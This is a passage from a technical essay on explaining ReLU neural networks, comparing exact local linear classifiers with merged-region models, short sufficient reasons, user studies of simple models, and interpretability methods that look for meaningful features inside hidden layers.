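A good reply to this is that the bank should use the simpler model. Its weights are then the reasons for the decisions, and nobody needs to ask whether it resembles the network. Sudjianto and Zhang prefer inherently interpretable models for this sort of reason. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of explaining black boxes.

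The reply seems decisive for the FICO data, because a single logistic regression predicts as well as the network and needs no lookup table. Training the network was still useful, because its failure to beat the regression showed that the regression is good enough.

The reply is weaker where the simpler model predicts worse, as with the circles. It also doesn't help people the network has already made decisions about. The Austrian phone customer was entitled to a description of the procedure "actually applied", and a regression that the company adopted afterwards would not describe that procedure. An auditor examining a network in use has the same problem. In both cases, the exact local classifier is the better starting point, even if few records share its region.

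### Later methods for merging regions

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026), the closest recent successor to Aletheia, also replaces the original network with a simpler model. It first trains a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep network, then clusters the student's activation patterns into a chosen number of groups and fits a linear model in each. Inputs with the same activation pattern always share a group in REALM, but they could end up in different groups in the earlier *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which clustered the sizes of the hidden neurons' outputs.

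REALM also explains why an input belongs to its group. A separate logistic regression, which Cheng and colleagues call the explanatory gate, predicts the group from the input features. When they let the gate assign the groups, performance fell by at most 1.6% on any of six datasets. On tabular data, the prediction then needs only two layers of linear models and neither network. On images, the linear models use features from the student network's convolutional layers, so that part of the student is still needed.

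The price in accuracy is visible on tabular data:

| Data | Deep network | Student network | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type, AUC (higher is better) | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 |
| Hourly bicycle rentals, error (lower is better) | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 |
| California house prices, error (lower is better) | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 |

The shallow student was almost as accurate as the deep network, so most of the loss in accuracy came from replacing the student's exact regions with a few linear models. On the forest data, an ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.937, and REALM's AUC was about midway between that and the deep network's.

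More groups can recover some of the accuracy but make the explanation less stable. Cheng and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which linear scores assign each input to one of $K$ groups and random noise disturbs the input. Their bound guarantees some stability only if the winning group's lead over the runner-up is greater than

$$2\sigma B\sqrt{2\ln(K-1)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $B$ limits the size of the scoring weights. Going from 5 groups to 150 nearly doubles the required lead. Each group also gets fewer records, so its weights are harder to estimate.

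In practice, the best number of groups varied by dataset. For bicycle rentals, 10 groups gave the lowest error. For forest types, performance kept improving up to 200 groups, the most Cheng and colleagues tried, but they settled on 30 to keep the model interpretable. Even 30 groups are a lot to read, because with 54 features and seven forest types, the linear models have more than 11,000 weights in total. Cheng and colleagues also note that the fitted models retain nearly all the features.

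### Networks with fewer regions

Another approach is to give the network itself fewer regions. The simplified network is still piecewise linear, so its local classifiers remain exact and need no refitting.

In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) edit a network after training. They shift the biases of neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, so that they stop switching, and they merge neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional. They wanted to speed up optimisation software and did not study explanations. On networks with two inputs and 125 hidden neurons, the edits reduced the average number of regions from 6,717 to 5,670, which is still far too many for a reader to follow, and more than quadrupled the average error, from 0.023 to 0.101.

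Sparse training might simplify the description more. Sudjianto and Zhang report that an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of the weights to the quantity that training minimises, reduced a network trained on circles data to slightly more than ten local models with nonzero weights. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (2023) lists ReLU networks with Aletheia and sparsification among its inherently interpretable models.

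But the penalty does not reliably reduce the number of regions. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that the penalty reduced the number on a standard two-input test function, while dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, increased it. Plate and colleagues used the same function and the same layout of five layers of 25 neurons, but their penalised networks averaged 8,560 regions, compared with 6,717 for the unpenalised ones. Their penalty was small, which may explain why the results differ.

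It may be better to train for larger regions directly. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) trains networks so that their derivatives, which are the decision features, stay stable over larger areas around the data. Ordinary training may already help a little. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) measures how densely regions are packed where the data lie, and proves that the density is lower in networks that learn low-dimensional representations of their inputs.

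Other researchers want more regions, because a network with more of them can fit more complicated functions. In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) add a penalty early in training that pulls the neurons' boundaries towards the data, so that they divide the surrounding space into more regions. This improved performance on toy problems. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it raised accuracy early in training but left the final accuracy about the same or slightly better, so at that scale the extra regions gave little benefit to offset having less data in each.

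## The view that an explanation must be short

Merging regions leaves fewer linear models to read, but each one can still have a weight for every feature. People who think an explanation must be short find that too long. They argue that a formula explains nothing to someone who cannot follow it, however exactly it matches the network.

### Stepping through a model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict test of this kind, called simulatability. A model passes if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human abilities limit how far people can disagree about it. By this test, no type of model is interpretable in itself, because a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural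 network.

The three-neuron network passes the test, since anyone can work out its score in about a minute. A logistic regression on 784 pixels fails, because one image would take more than two hours at ten seconds per multiplication. The local classifiers of an image network have 784 weights for each class, so they fail even if the reader only wants to understand one region.

The exact view fits better with what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. A pixel's weight can have a clear meaning even when there are too many weights to add up by hand.

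Researchers still use simulatability as a criterion. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of decision trees to satisfy it. But *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that there is no standard way to measure it.

### Reasons that fix a decision

An explanation can also be short because it covers only one decision. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that no feature in the set can be dropped, though a different set may be smaller. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if their values changed.

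Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a model reject papers. An author might learn that the model rejected a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which is a sufficient reason for rejection regardless of its content. Or the author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance, which is a contrastive explanation. The Court of Justice suggested something similar, telling people how different data would have changed their credit assessment.

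*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "abductive explanation" and "prime implicant explanation" as other terms for a sufficient reason, and "necessary reason" as another term for a contrastive explanation.

A sufficient reason can explain a decision that decision features do not. At (0, 0), the three-neuron network's decision features are both zero, so they do not explain why the input is in the positive class. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ must both lie between 0 and 3, keeping $x_1$ at 0 keeps the score at 1 or above, whatever the value of $x_2$. But if $x_2$ stays at 0 and $x_1$ rises to 3, the score falls to −2. So "$x_1$ is 0" is a sufficient reason for the decision, and "$x_2$ is 0" is not.

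Whether $x_1 = 0$ is enough depends on the permitted range of the inputs. If they could go up to 4, it would no longer be enough, because the score at (0, 4) is −1. The definition in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) therefore gives each feature a lower and an upper bound.

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, apply these ideas to whole models. They call a model interpretable only if every decision has both a short sufficient reason and a short contrastive explanation. They prove that if every decision has a short sufficient reason, every decision also has a short contrastive explanation. Suppose that every decision has a sufficient reason of at most $k$ features. If the model classifies two inputs differently, copying the values in the second input's sufficient reason into the first input must change the first input's class. This changes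 at most $k$ features.

A model can have short contrastive explanations but no short sufficient reason. For example, if a model checks whether the number of "yes" features is even, changing any one feature changes the answer. Each feature is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself, but every sufficient reason includes all the features.

### A one-line model with long reasons

Linear classifiers can fail this standard badly. Take 784 yes-or-no features, as many as the pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image, and give each a weight of 1. The model answers "yes" if more than half the features are "yes":

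$$x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_{784} > 392$$

Suppose that all 784 features are "yes". A sufficient reason must guarantee the answer even if every feature outside it changes to "no", so it must contain 393 features. Any 393 are enough, which gives about $3 \times 10^{234}$ equally short reasons. The contrastive explanations are nearly as long, because at least 392 features must change to change the answer. Cooper and colleagues use the same rule, with an odd number of features, as an example of a model whose reasons must contain just over half the features.

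But anyone can understand this model. Its complete description is "count the yeses and see whether they are more than half", and a patient person could apply it to an input in several minutes. The length of the smallest sufficient reason is therefore a poor measure of how hard a model is to understand, because it measures how many features the decision depends on, and a simple rule can depend on many. A customer might still object to a refusal that came with 393 reasons, so requiring short explanations makes more sense for explaining single decisions than for judging models.

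The standard also severely restricts what a model can do. Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has a sufficient reason of at most $k$ features, then at most $2k^k$ different reasons cover every possible input. For $k = 3$ that is 54 reasons, however many features the model has. They say that shallow decision trees are the only commonly used models that meet the standard, since every decision of a tree with depth at most $k$ has a sufficient reason of at most $k$ features.

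Shorter trees lose more accuracy on some datasets than on others. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, trees limited to two questions per example classified 68% of test examples correctly, and trees limited to six classified 92% correctly. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the same change raised accuracy only from 64% to 67%.

### Using regions to guarantee a reason

Checking that a set of features is sufficient means ruling out every input that keeps their values but gets a different class. The regions make this possible for a ReLU network. In the example with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 3, the input can lie in any of three regions. The score is 2 in the first two and $7 - 2x_2$ in the third, where it reaches its minimum of 1 at $x_2 = 3$. The score is always positive, so fixing $x_1 = 0$ guarantees the class for every permitted value of $x_2$, and this can be shown without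 sampling.

Software can do the same for larger networks. *Slice and Explain* (2026) describes a method that represents each ReLU with a variable for whether it is on or off. A solver searches the combinations for an input that breaks the guarantee. The method starts with all the features and checks them one at a time, removing each one if the solver finds no such input when that feature's value isn't fixed. The resulting set is minimal, meaning that no other feature can be removed from it, but removing features in a different order may give a smaller set.

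Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the regions more directly, with explanations made of linear inequalities instead of feature values. To explain why a network chose a class, their method starts with the inequalities that define the input's region, as OpenBox does. It adds inequalities that require the chosen class to score higher than each of the others. It then checks every inequality with a linear program, removes the redundant ones and presents the rest.

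The explanation guarantees that any input satisfying the remaining inequalities gets the same class. It also gives slightly more information than an OpenBox explanation, because it shows where the decision changes within the region.

For the input (0.5, 0) in the three-neuron network, the method gives $x_1 - x_2 > 0$, $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. The first inequality is irrelevant to the decision. It separates (0.5, 0) from inputs such as (0, 0), which have the same class and even the same score. The method removes an inequality only if doing so leaves the region unchanged, so it keeps this one. Woods and colleagues call the result a "minimally complete explanation", but although it is a minimal description of the region, it includes more than is needed to explain the class.

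A second procedure explains why the network did not predict some other class. It first checks whether the network predicts that class anywhere in the input's region. If so, the explanation is the inequality that compares the two classes' scores. If not, the procedure tries activation patterns that differ from the original in one neuron, then in two, and so on, until it finds a region where the network predicts the other class. The explanation is then the set of inequalities that differ between the two regions.

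For (0.5, 0), the search succeeds when it switches $h_3$ on, so the explanation for "why not negative?" is that $x_1 - x_2$ is not above 1. But at (1.5, 0) the difference is 1.5 and the network's output is still "positive", because in that region the class changes only when the difference exceeds 3. The inequality marks the boundary between two regions, so an applicant who acted on an explanation like this could meet its condition and be refused again.

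Woods and colleagues designed the method for control policies, which choose the actions of an autonomous system. They provide code but report no experiments, so its performance on a real policy is unknown. By their analysis, the first procedure solves a number of linear programs proportional to the number of neurons $n$, while the second may have to check up to $2^n$ patterns. They expect the second to stop much sooner in practice. However, a network with 484 hidden neurons, like the one in the OpenAPI experiments, has 116,886 patterns that differ from a given one in two neurons and about 19 million that differ in three.

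The explanations can also be very long. For that network, the first procedure would start with 493 inequalities, each with 784 weights. Woods and colleagues concede that explanations like these are "arguably not very satisfying" and suggest training networks with sparse weights. They also suggest listing a region's corners, which would give the range of each input. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this could work for a controller with a few sensors but not for an image classifier.

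### The difficulty of finding the smallest reason

For linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy. Barceló and colleagues measure each feature's importance by how far changing it would move the score towards the other class. They then select features, most important first, until the decision is certain.

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and a rule that answers "yes" if the total is at least 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6. The importances of its features are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1, so the first, third and fourth features are the most important. With those three fixed, the total cannot fall below 6. With only the first and third fixed, it can fall to 4. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has three features.

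Sorting does not work for a deep network, because a feature's effect depends on the region. Barceló and colleagues compared how hard several questions are for different models:

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features fix the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that fixes it? | polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
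| What is the smallest change that alters it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Researchers believe $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder still. Finding the smallest reason for a network's decision involves searching through possible sets of features and, for each set, searching for inputs that share those feature values but get a different decision.

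Barceló and colleagues propose that a type of model is more interpretable if such questions are easier to answer for it. They do not claim that this is the right definition, and the majority rule shows why. An algorithm can find the rule's smallest reason immediately, but that reason still has 393 features. Conversely, a shallow decision tree always has a short reason, even though finding the shortest one is NP-complete for decision trees in general.

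These are also worst-case results, and solvers often do better on particular networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the checks by using a smaller, simplified network. Any reason that is sufficient for the simplified network is also sufficient for the original, but it may contain unnecessary features. The reason shrinks as the method gradually restores detail. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use bounds on the network's outputs to discard irrelevant features. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than an earlier tool, VeriX+, on medium-sized and large networks.

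### Reasons that almost always hold

A reason that must guarantee the model's answer for every possible input can be very long. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model answers "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. When every feature is "yes", a sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 others. But if the first feature is "yes" and the others are random, the model answers "yes" with a probability of at least 0.999999. Most people would willingly say that the model answered "yes" because of the first feature.

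Accepting less than complete certainty does not always shorten a reason enough. In the majority example, complete certainty takes 393 features, and 95% certainty still takes about 46. The probabilities also assume that each remaining feature is an independent coin toss. Real features are related, and most random images look nothing like photographs, so the 95% may not hold for the inputs a model actually receives.

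Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, first limit an explanation's length and then look for the most reliable one within that limit. They argue that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting variables. These limits on memory and reasoning suggest that 46 features are too many, though a reader with the explanation on paper does not need to memorise it.

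These explanations are linear models with at most $k$ nonzero weights, and each must match the model's output exactly on the input being explained. In one example, a model offers a borrower a loan at 8% interest, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio took 3 percentage points off the rate and a short credit history added 11. A sufficient reason could name the two features but would not show that one lowered the rate and the other raised it. In experiments, these explanations were more reliable than LIME's, which often failed to reproduce the model's prediction. However, the sparse linear models are still approximations for other inputs, and finding the best one for a neural network is even harder than finding the smallest sufficient reason.

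### Whether people use simple models well

If short, visible models are better explanations, people should be able to perform some task better with them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but some were told that the model used two features and others eight, and only some could see the weights.

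The two-feature model used an easy formula. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But when they gave their own estimates, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. On average, their estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

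The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model prices it at about 1.5 million dollars, which is too high because the model gives full value to unneeded bathrooms. Although the weights made this problem visible, people who could see them corrected the price less than people who could not.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of visible weights on correcting the model |
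|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | worse |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | people first made their own estimates | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, since a warning that drew attention to the odd layout removed the difference.

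The results partly support the view that explanations must be short. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worse than the other groups at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that even eight weights can be too many. However, the two-feature formula met Lipton's test and still did not improve people's decisions. The participants were also members of the public using a model for advice. An auditor instead looks for faults in a model, as the researchers did when they used the visible weight on bathrooms to find apartments that the model would misprice.

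The experiments also answer an objection in the forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* that a model people can simulate can be no better than a human. Any of the participants could have calculated the two-feature formula's predictions by hand, but the formula still predicted prices better than they did, because following a calculation is much easier than discovering it.

### The exact view's reply

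A defender of exact decision features can reply that counting weights is the wrong way to measure length, because people do not read a picture one pixel at a time. The features for ankle boots and bags had 784 weights, but when they were displayed as an image, a viewer could see at a glance that the network relied on the heel and ankle of the boot. Lipton notes that Ribeiro and colleagues also count a model as interpretable if it can be readily presented with "visual or textual artifacts".

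This reply is a good one when nearby pixels have similar weights, because a viewer can then see at a glance which parts of the image matter. The viewer still could not see how those parts add up, and so could not predict a close decision. But the unconstrained features for coats and pullovers were cluttered, and displaying them as a picture did not help. The reply also does not apply to a credit record, because its 35 features do not form a picture.

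A different reply is that training can make the weights sparse. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, train linear classifiers with small whole-number weights by minimising

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + C \times \text{number of features used}$$

The constant $C$ is the penalty for each feature. If it is 0.01, the method adds a feature only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. Ustun and Rudin used this approach to build a clinical tool for diagnosing sleep apnoea, and report that restricting the weights in this way reduces accuracy only slightly.

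For a neural network, however, sparse weights do not guarantee sparse decision features. Suppose each of eight first-layer neurons has nonzero weights on only 98 of the 784 pixels, so seven-eighths of the first layer's weights are zero. If each neuron uses different pixels, together they cover the whole image, and a local classifier can have a nonzero weight for every pixel. To get short explanations, training would have to make the neurons use the same few pixels.

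The best reply in defense of the exact view is that the exact decision features do not depend on who computes them, which leaves much less room for choosing a convenient explanation. A sufficient reason is also exactly true of the network, but a decision can have many sufficient reasons, and someone has to choose which to present. A bank could truthfully give a rejected applicant the reason that sounds least objectionable and leave out another that mentions age.

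## The view that the meaningful features lie inside the network

Exact decision features, merged regions and sufficient reasons all describe a decision in terms of the network's inputs. Many people who study large networks think these are the wrong terms to use, because a single pixel means very little on its own, unlike a named field in a credit record. If someone shifts a photograph of a boot ten pixels to the left, it still shows a boot, but the weights that fell on the heel now fall on something else. A person would explain the picture by pointing to the heel and the laces, and these researchers hope that a network's hidden layers compute features of that kind.

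The three-neuron network shows the appeal of this. In the three regions where $h_3$ is on, the weight of $x_2$ is −1, +1 and −2. In terms of the first hidden layer, all three classifiers are the same:

$$\text{score} = 3 - h_1 - 2h_2$$

Both hidden features always count against the positive class. They are also easy to describe, since $h_1$ is the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and $h_2$ is the amount by which $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2. In a large network, someone has to find out what the hidden features are.

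### Why single neurons and directions fall short

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture asked what basic unit should be used to describe a neural network. The single neuron is the obvious candidate, and it has had successes. Other researchers had identified neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1 and replaced them with handwritten versions, with little loss in performance.

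Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps also to boats. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium, a language model, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

The next candidate is a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons. If a network has more features to represent than a layer has neurons, their directions can't all be at right angles, so one feature partly activates the directions of others. Researchers call this superposition. ReLU can keep the interference from spreading. In an example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If a later "car" neuron computes $\max(0,\, A + B - 1.5)$, a car wheel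 that sets both neurons to 1 gives 0.5, while a cat ear that sets only A to 1 gives 0.

This works only at the right scale. A cat ear strong enough to set A to 2 would also set the car neuron to 0.5. The hidden vector would point in the same direction, but the next layer would respond as it does to a car. Black and colleagues saw this effect in InceptionV1, where scaling up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar changed the prediction to "cheetah". They concluded that a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of scales, and that the theory of features as directions doesn't specify that range. They wanted to amend the theory rather than discard it, partly because the new class was often related to the old one, as cheetahs are to cougars.

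### Regions in the space of hidden activations

Black and colleagues keep the regions but define them in a hidden layer. For a vector entering some layer, they record which neurons it turns on in that layer and the following ones. They call this list of ones and zeros a spline code. It is an activation pattern for part of the network, so the vectors that share a code form a convex region on which that part of the network is linear. The code also records the route that the activations take through the later layers.

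In the three-neuron network, the second hidden layer receives the vector $(h_1, h_2)$, and the code has a single digit, which is 1 if $h_3$ is on. The line $h_1 + 2h_2 = 1$ divides the space of these vectors into two regions, whereas the input space has seven.

A real network still has far too many regions to treat each one as a feature. The vector that enters one late layer of InceptionV1 has 40,768 entries, and every later neuron divides that space further. Regions that share an edge differ in the state of one neuron, so the network should usually transform their contents in similar ways. Black and colleagues therefore propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar transformations. They measure how near two regions are by the Hamming distance, which is the number of neurons on which their codes differ.

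### Clusters of activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2

Black and colleagues drew three predictions from this. The first was that a direction with several meanings overlaps with several groups of regions, each with one meaning.

To find such groups, they ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clumps of points, on hidden activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. Sharkey explained in a forum comment that for GPT-2 they took 6 of the 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) in each text and used all 3,072 neurons of a layer. Most clusters seemed to have a single meaning. Some InceptionV1 clusters contained particular types of animal, while some GPT-2 clusters contained strings of DNA and others particular emotional states.

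Clustering the codes instead of the activations also worked, although a code records only whether each neuron is on. One cluster in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and later layers had clusters for decimal points in numbers and for terms that describe groups of patients in medical trials.

This is weak evidence for regions in particular. Black and colleagues themselves point out that networks compute fairly smooth functions, so small enough areas of activation space ought to have one meaning. That would be true even of a network with no region edges. GPT-2 is close to such a network. Its activation function, GELU, is a smooth curve, so its codes don't mark out areas where the network is exactly linear. Black and colleagues also named the clusters by reading the examples in them, and they say, without giving a figure, that a majority had one meaning.

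Another test by Black and colleagues supported the view that directions carry meaning. They found 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorisation, a method for finding a small set of directions that can be added together to rebuild the data. On a strong version of their theory, even these directions should have passed through clusters with different meanings. But most of them matched a single meaning, although single neurons still looked highly polysemantic. They accept that some directions mean the same thing across all the regions of a layer.

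### Region edges between classes

The second prediction was that more region edges lie between inputs the network must distinguish. For pairs of images, Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between the two codes by the ordinary distance between the two hidden vectors. This gives the density of edges between the images and corrects for the greater distance between images of different classes.

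In the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained copy, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference grew in layers closer to the output, where the features are more informative about the class. Chance would almost never produce such a result ($p \approx 4 \times 10^{-46}$), but Black and colleagues call the difference "small, but significant". Even between images of the same class, the density was more than 80% of the average, so most edges are largely unrelated to the distinction between classes.

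They also moved in steps from one image's activations to another's and estimated the density at each step from 150 random points nearby. For two images of different classes, the density was highest in the middle, where the prediction passed through several other classes. They describe this trend as relatively weak. It may have another cause in the lower layers, where a point halfway between two images' activations may be unlike the activations of any real image.

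Some independent support comes from "Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why", a paper described in the forum post *On polytopes*. The paper found many regions around the training data early in training. Later, there were few regions near the data and many near the boundary between classes.

### Scaled activations

The third prediction concerned the cougar and the cheetah. If regions determine how far a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should tend to change where a scaled vector crosses many region edges.

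Black and colleagues scaled hidden vectors in InceptionV1 and plotted the density of edges. The density peaked about halfway between the original vector and zero. When they scaled the vectors up, the density fell, but the predicted class still changed often. They consider the prediction partly supported and suggest that the edges mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction is valid. Even that is doubtful, because the same peak appeared for directions made of random noise, which have no meaning.

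Black and colleagues suggest that large vectors can move a long way even when the transformation changes only slightly. Biases offer a simpler explanation for the changes of class. In the three-neuron network, the hidden vector (2, 0) has a score of 1 and (4, 0) has a score of −1. Doubling the vector changes the class, even though $h_3$ stays on, because it doubles the contributions of the hidden features but not the bias of 3. Black and colleagues say that a fully linear network would keep its prediction when its activations are scaled, but this holds only if the later layers have no biases. Some of the changes of class that led them to doubt directions may therefore be unrelated to regions.

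### Objections to regions as units of meaning

Black and colleagues are not sure whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks. One drawback is that clustering puts every activation in exactly one group. If a layer represents ten independent yes-or-no features, ten directions can describe it, but the features have 1,024 combinations, and each might need its own cluster. Sharkey conceded on the forum that this was a "non-decompositional approach". He suggested looking for directions among the codes, so that several could apply to an input at once, but he expected them to interfere with one another.

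Another difficulty is that the Hamming distance between codes counts every neuron equally, whatever its effect. In the three-neuron network, switching off $h_2$ alone can reverse the sign of $x_2$'s weight. Yet the regions "on, on, off" and "off, off, off" differ in two neurons and have the same constant score. Black and colleagues assume that no neuron has unusually large weights, and they mention that one could compare the regions' weight matrices directly. That would be a better measure, but it takes much more computation.

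For language models there is a more specific objection. GPT-2 applies an operation called LayerNorm to a vector before each of its fully connected (MLP) layers. Leaving out some details, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \operatorname{mean}(x)}{\operatorname{sd}(x)}$$

LayerNorm turns both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a forum post, argues from this that scaling a vector can never move it into another region of the next MLP layer. The argument is correct, but it covers only one direction at a time, and "monosemantic" in the title only means that the layer applies the same linear function at every scale. If another feature adds (3, 0, 0) to the first vector, LayerNorm turns the result, (4, 2, 3), into (1.22, −1.22,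 0), which may well lie in a different region. A reader raised this point and the post's author agreed. So regions could still matter when a model combines features, even though scaling alone doesn't change the region.

### Directions, regions and weights since 2022

Most later work treats features as directions. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Beren Millidge, who had worked on the 2022 paper, came to a similar view in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a post he called "pretty speculative". He thought the features inside networks combine almost linearly.

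Sparse autoencoders have not settled the debate. They explain only about 80% of the variance in a language model's activations, according to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher's newsletter. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder is itself piecewise linear and divides activation space into regions, and that k-means, a standard clustering method, is a special case of a sparse autoencoder. Clustering and dictionaries of directions are therefore more closely related than the debate suggests. Black and colleagues had already described clustering as a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time.

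There is also direct evidence that moving activations in a straight line can fail. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model of a car on a hill. When researchers moved the model's activations in a straight line from one position of the car to another, the output became garbled along parts of the path. Sometimes the path passed through the activations for a third position, and the car jumped there.

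Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, returned to regions for this sort of reason. They model the activations of the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as overlapping clouds of points. They describe each activation by the centre of its cloud and its position relative to that centre, so one region can contain several local directions. This often worked better than sparse autoencoders for steering a model's behaviour. However, they fit their regions to the activations, and the edges of these regions are not where the network's neurons switch. Their results support the idea that meaning is local, but not the claim that activation patterns define the local regions.

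Sharkey and his 2022 co-author Dan Braun moved from studying activations to studying weights. In *41*, an episode of Filan's interview podcast (2025), Sharkey said that activations are the results of a network's computations, whereas its weights are closer to the computations themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They tried to make each component as simple as possible and to need only a few components for any one input. They tested this method only on toy models.

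Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in the incoming vector and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output. For a given input, most pieces should be unnecessary, and removing any combination of the unnecessary ones should leave the output almost unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

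The resulting pieces were about as easy to interpret as the units that rival methods find, and changing one by hand altered the model's predictions of emoticons. But the guarantee is still weak. The KL divergence between the original output and the new one, which is zero when the two are identical, was 0.83 after the adversary had searched for 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues insist on the adversary because one could otherwise invent a separate component for every training input, each chosen to give the right output. The result would reproduce the model's behaviour on the training data, but it would be a lookup table that wouldn't explain how the model works. The exact view faces a related problem. Its list of local classifiers is more informative than a lookup table, since their weights come from the network and hold throughout a region. But when nearly every borrower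 has a separate region, as in the FICO network, the list, like the lookup table, describes shared machinery again and again.

Explaining a network may require both activation directions and weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) objects that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which split matches what the model does on real data. It uses features found in the activations to choose a split, and applies the method to models as large as Qwen-3-8B. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided about whether a network has one true decomposition, and that researchers have to be "opinionated" about what makes an explanation good.

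### The exact view's reply

A defender of exact decision features can answer that input weights don't need a person to label them. The designers of a credit model already know what "number of late payments" means. A hidden feature has no name until someone studies examples and proposes one, and the name may be wrong. Black and colleagues labelled one of their GPT-2 clusters as words followed by commas "(or conjunctive pronouns?)". They also cite work on BERT, another language model, showing that the examples that most activate a neuron can suggest a simple concept when the neuron encodes something more complex. Bushnaq and colleagues automate the labelling, which saves effort, but someone still has to check the resulting interpretation.

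Hidden features also depend on how a network is built, whereas decision features depend only on the scores it computes.

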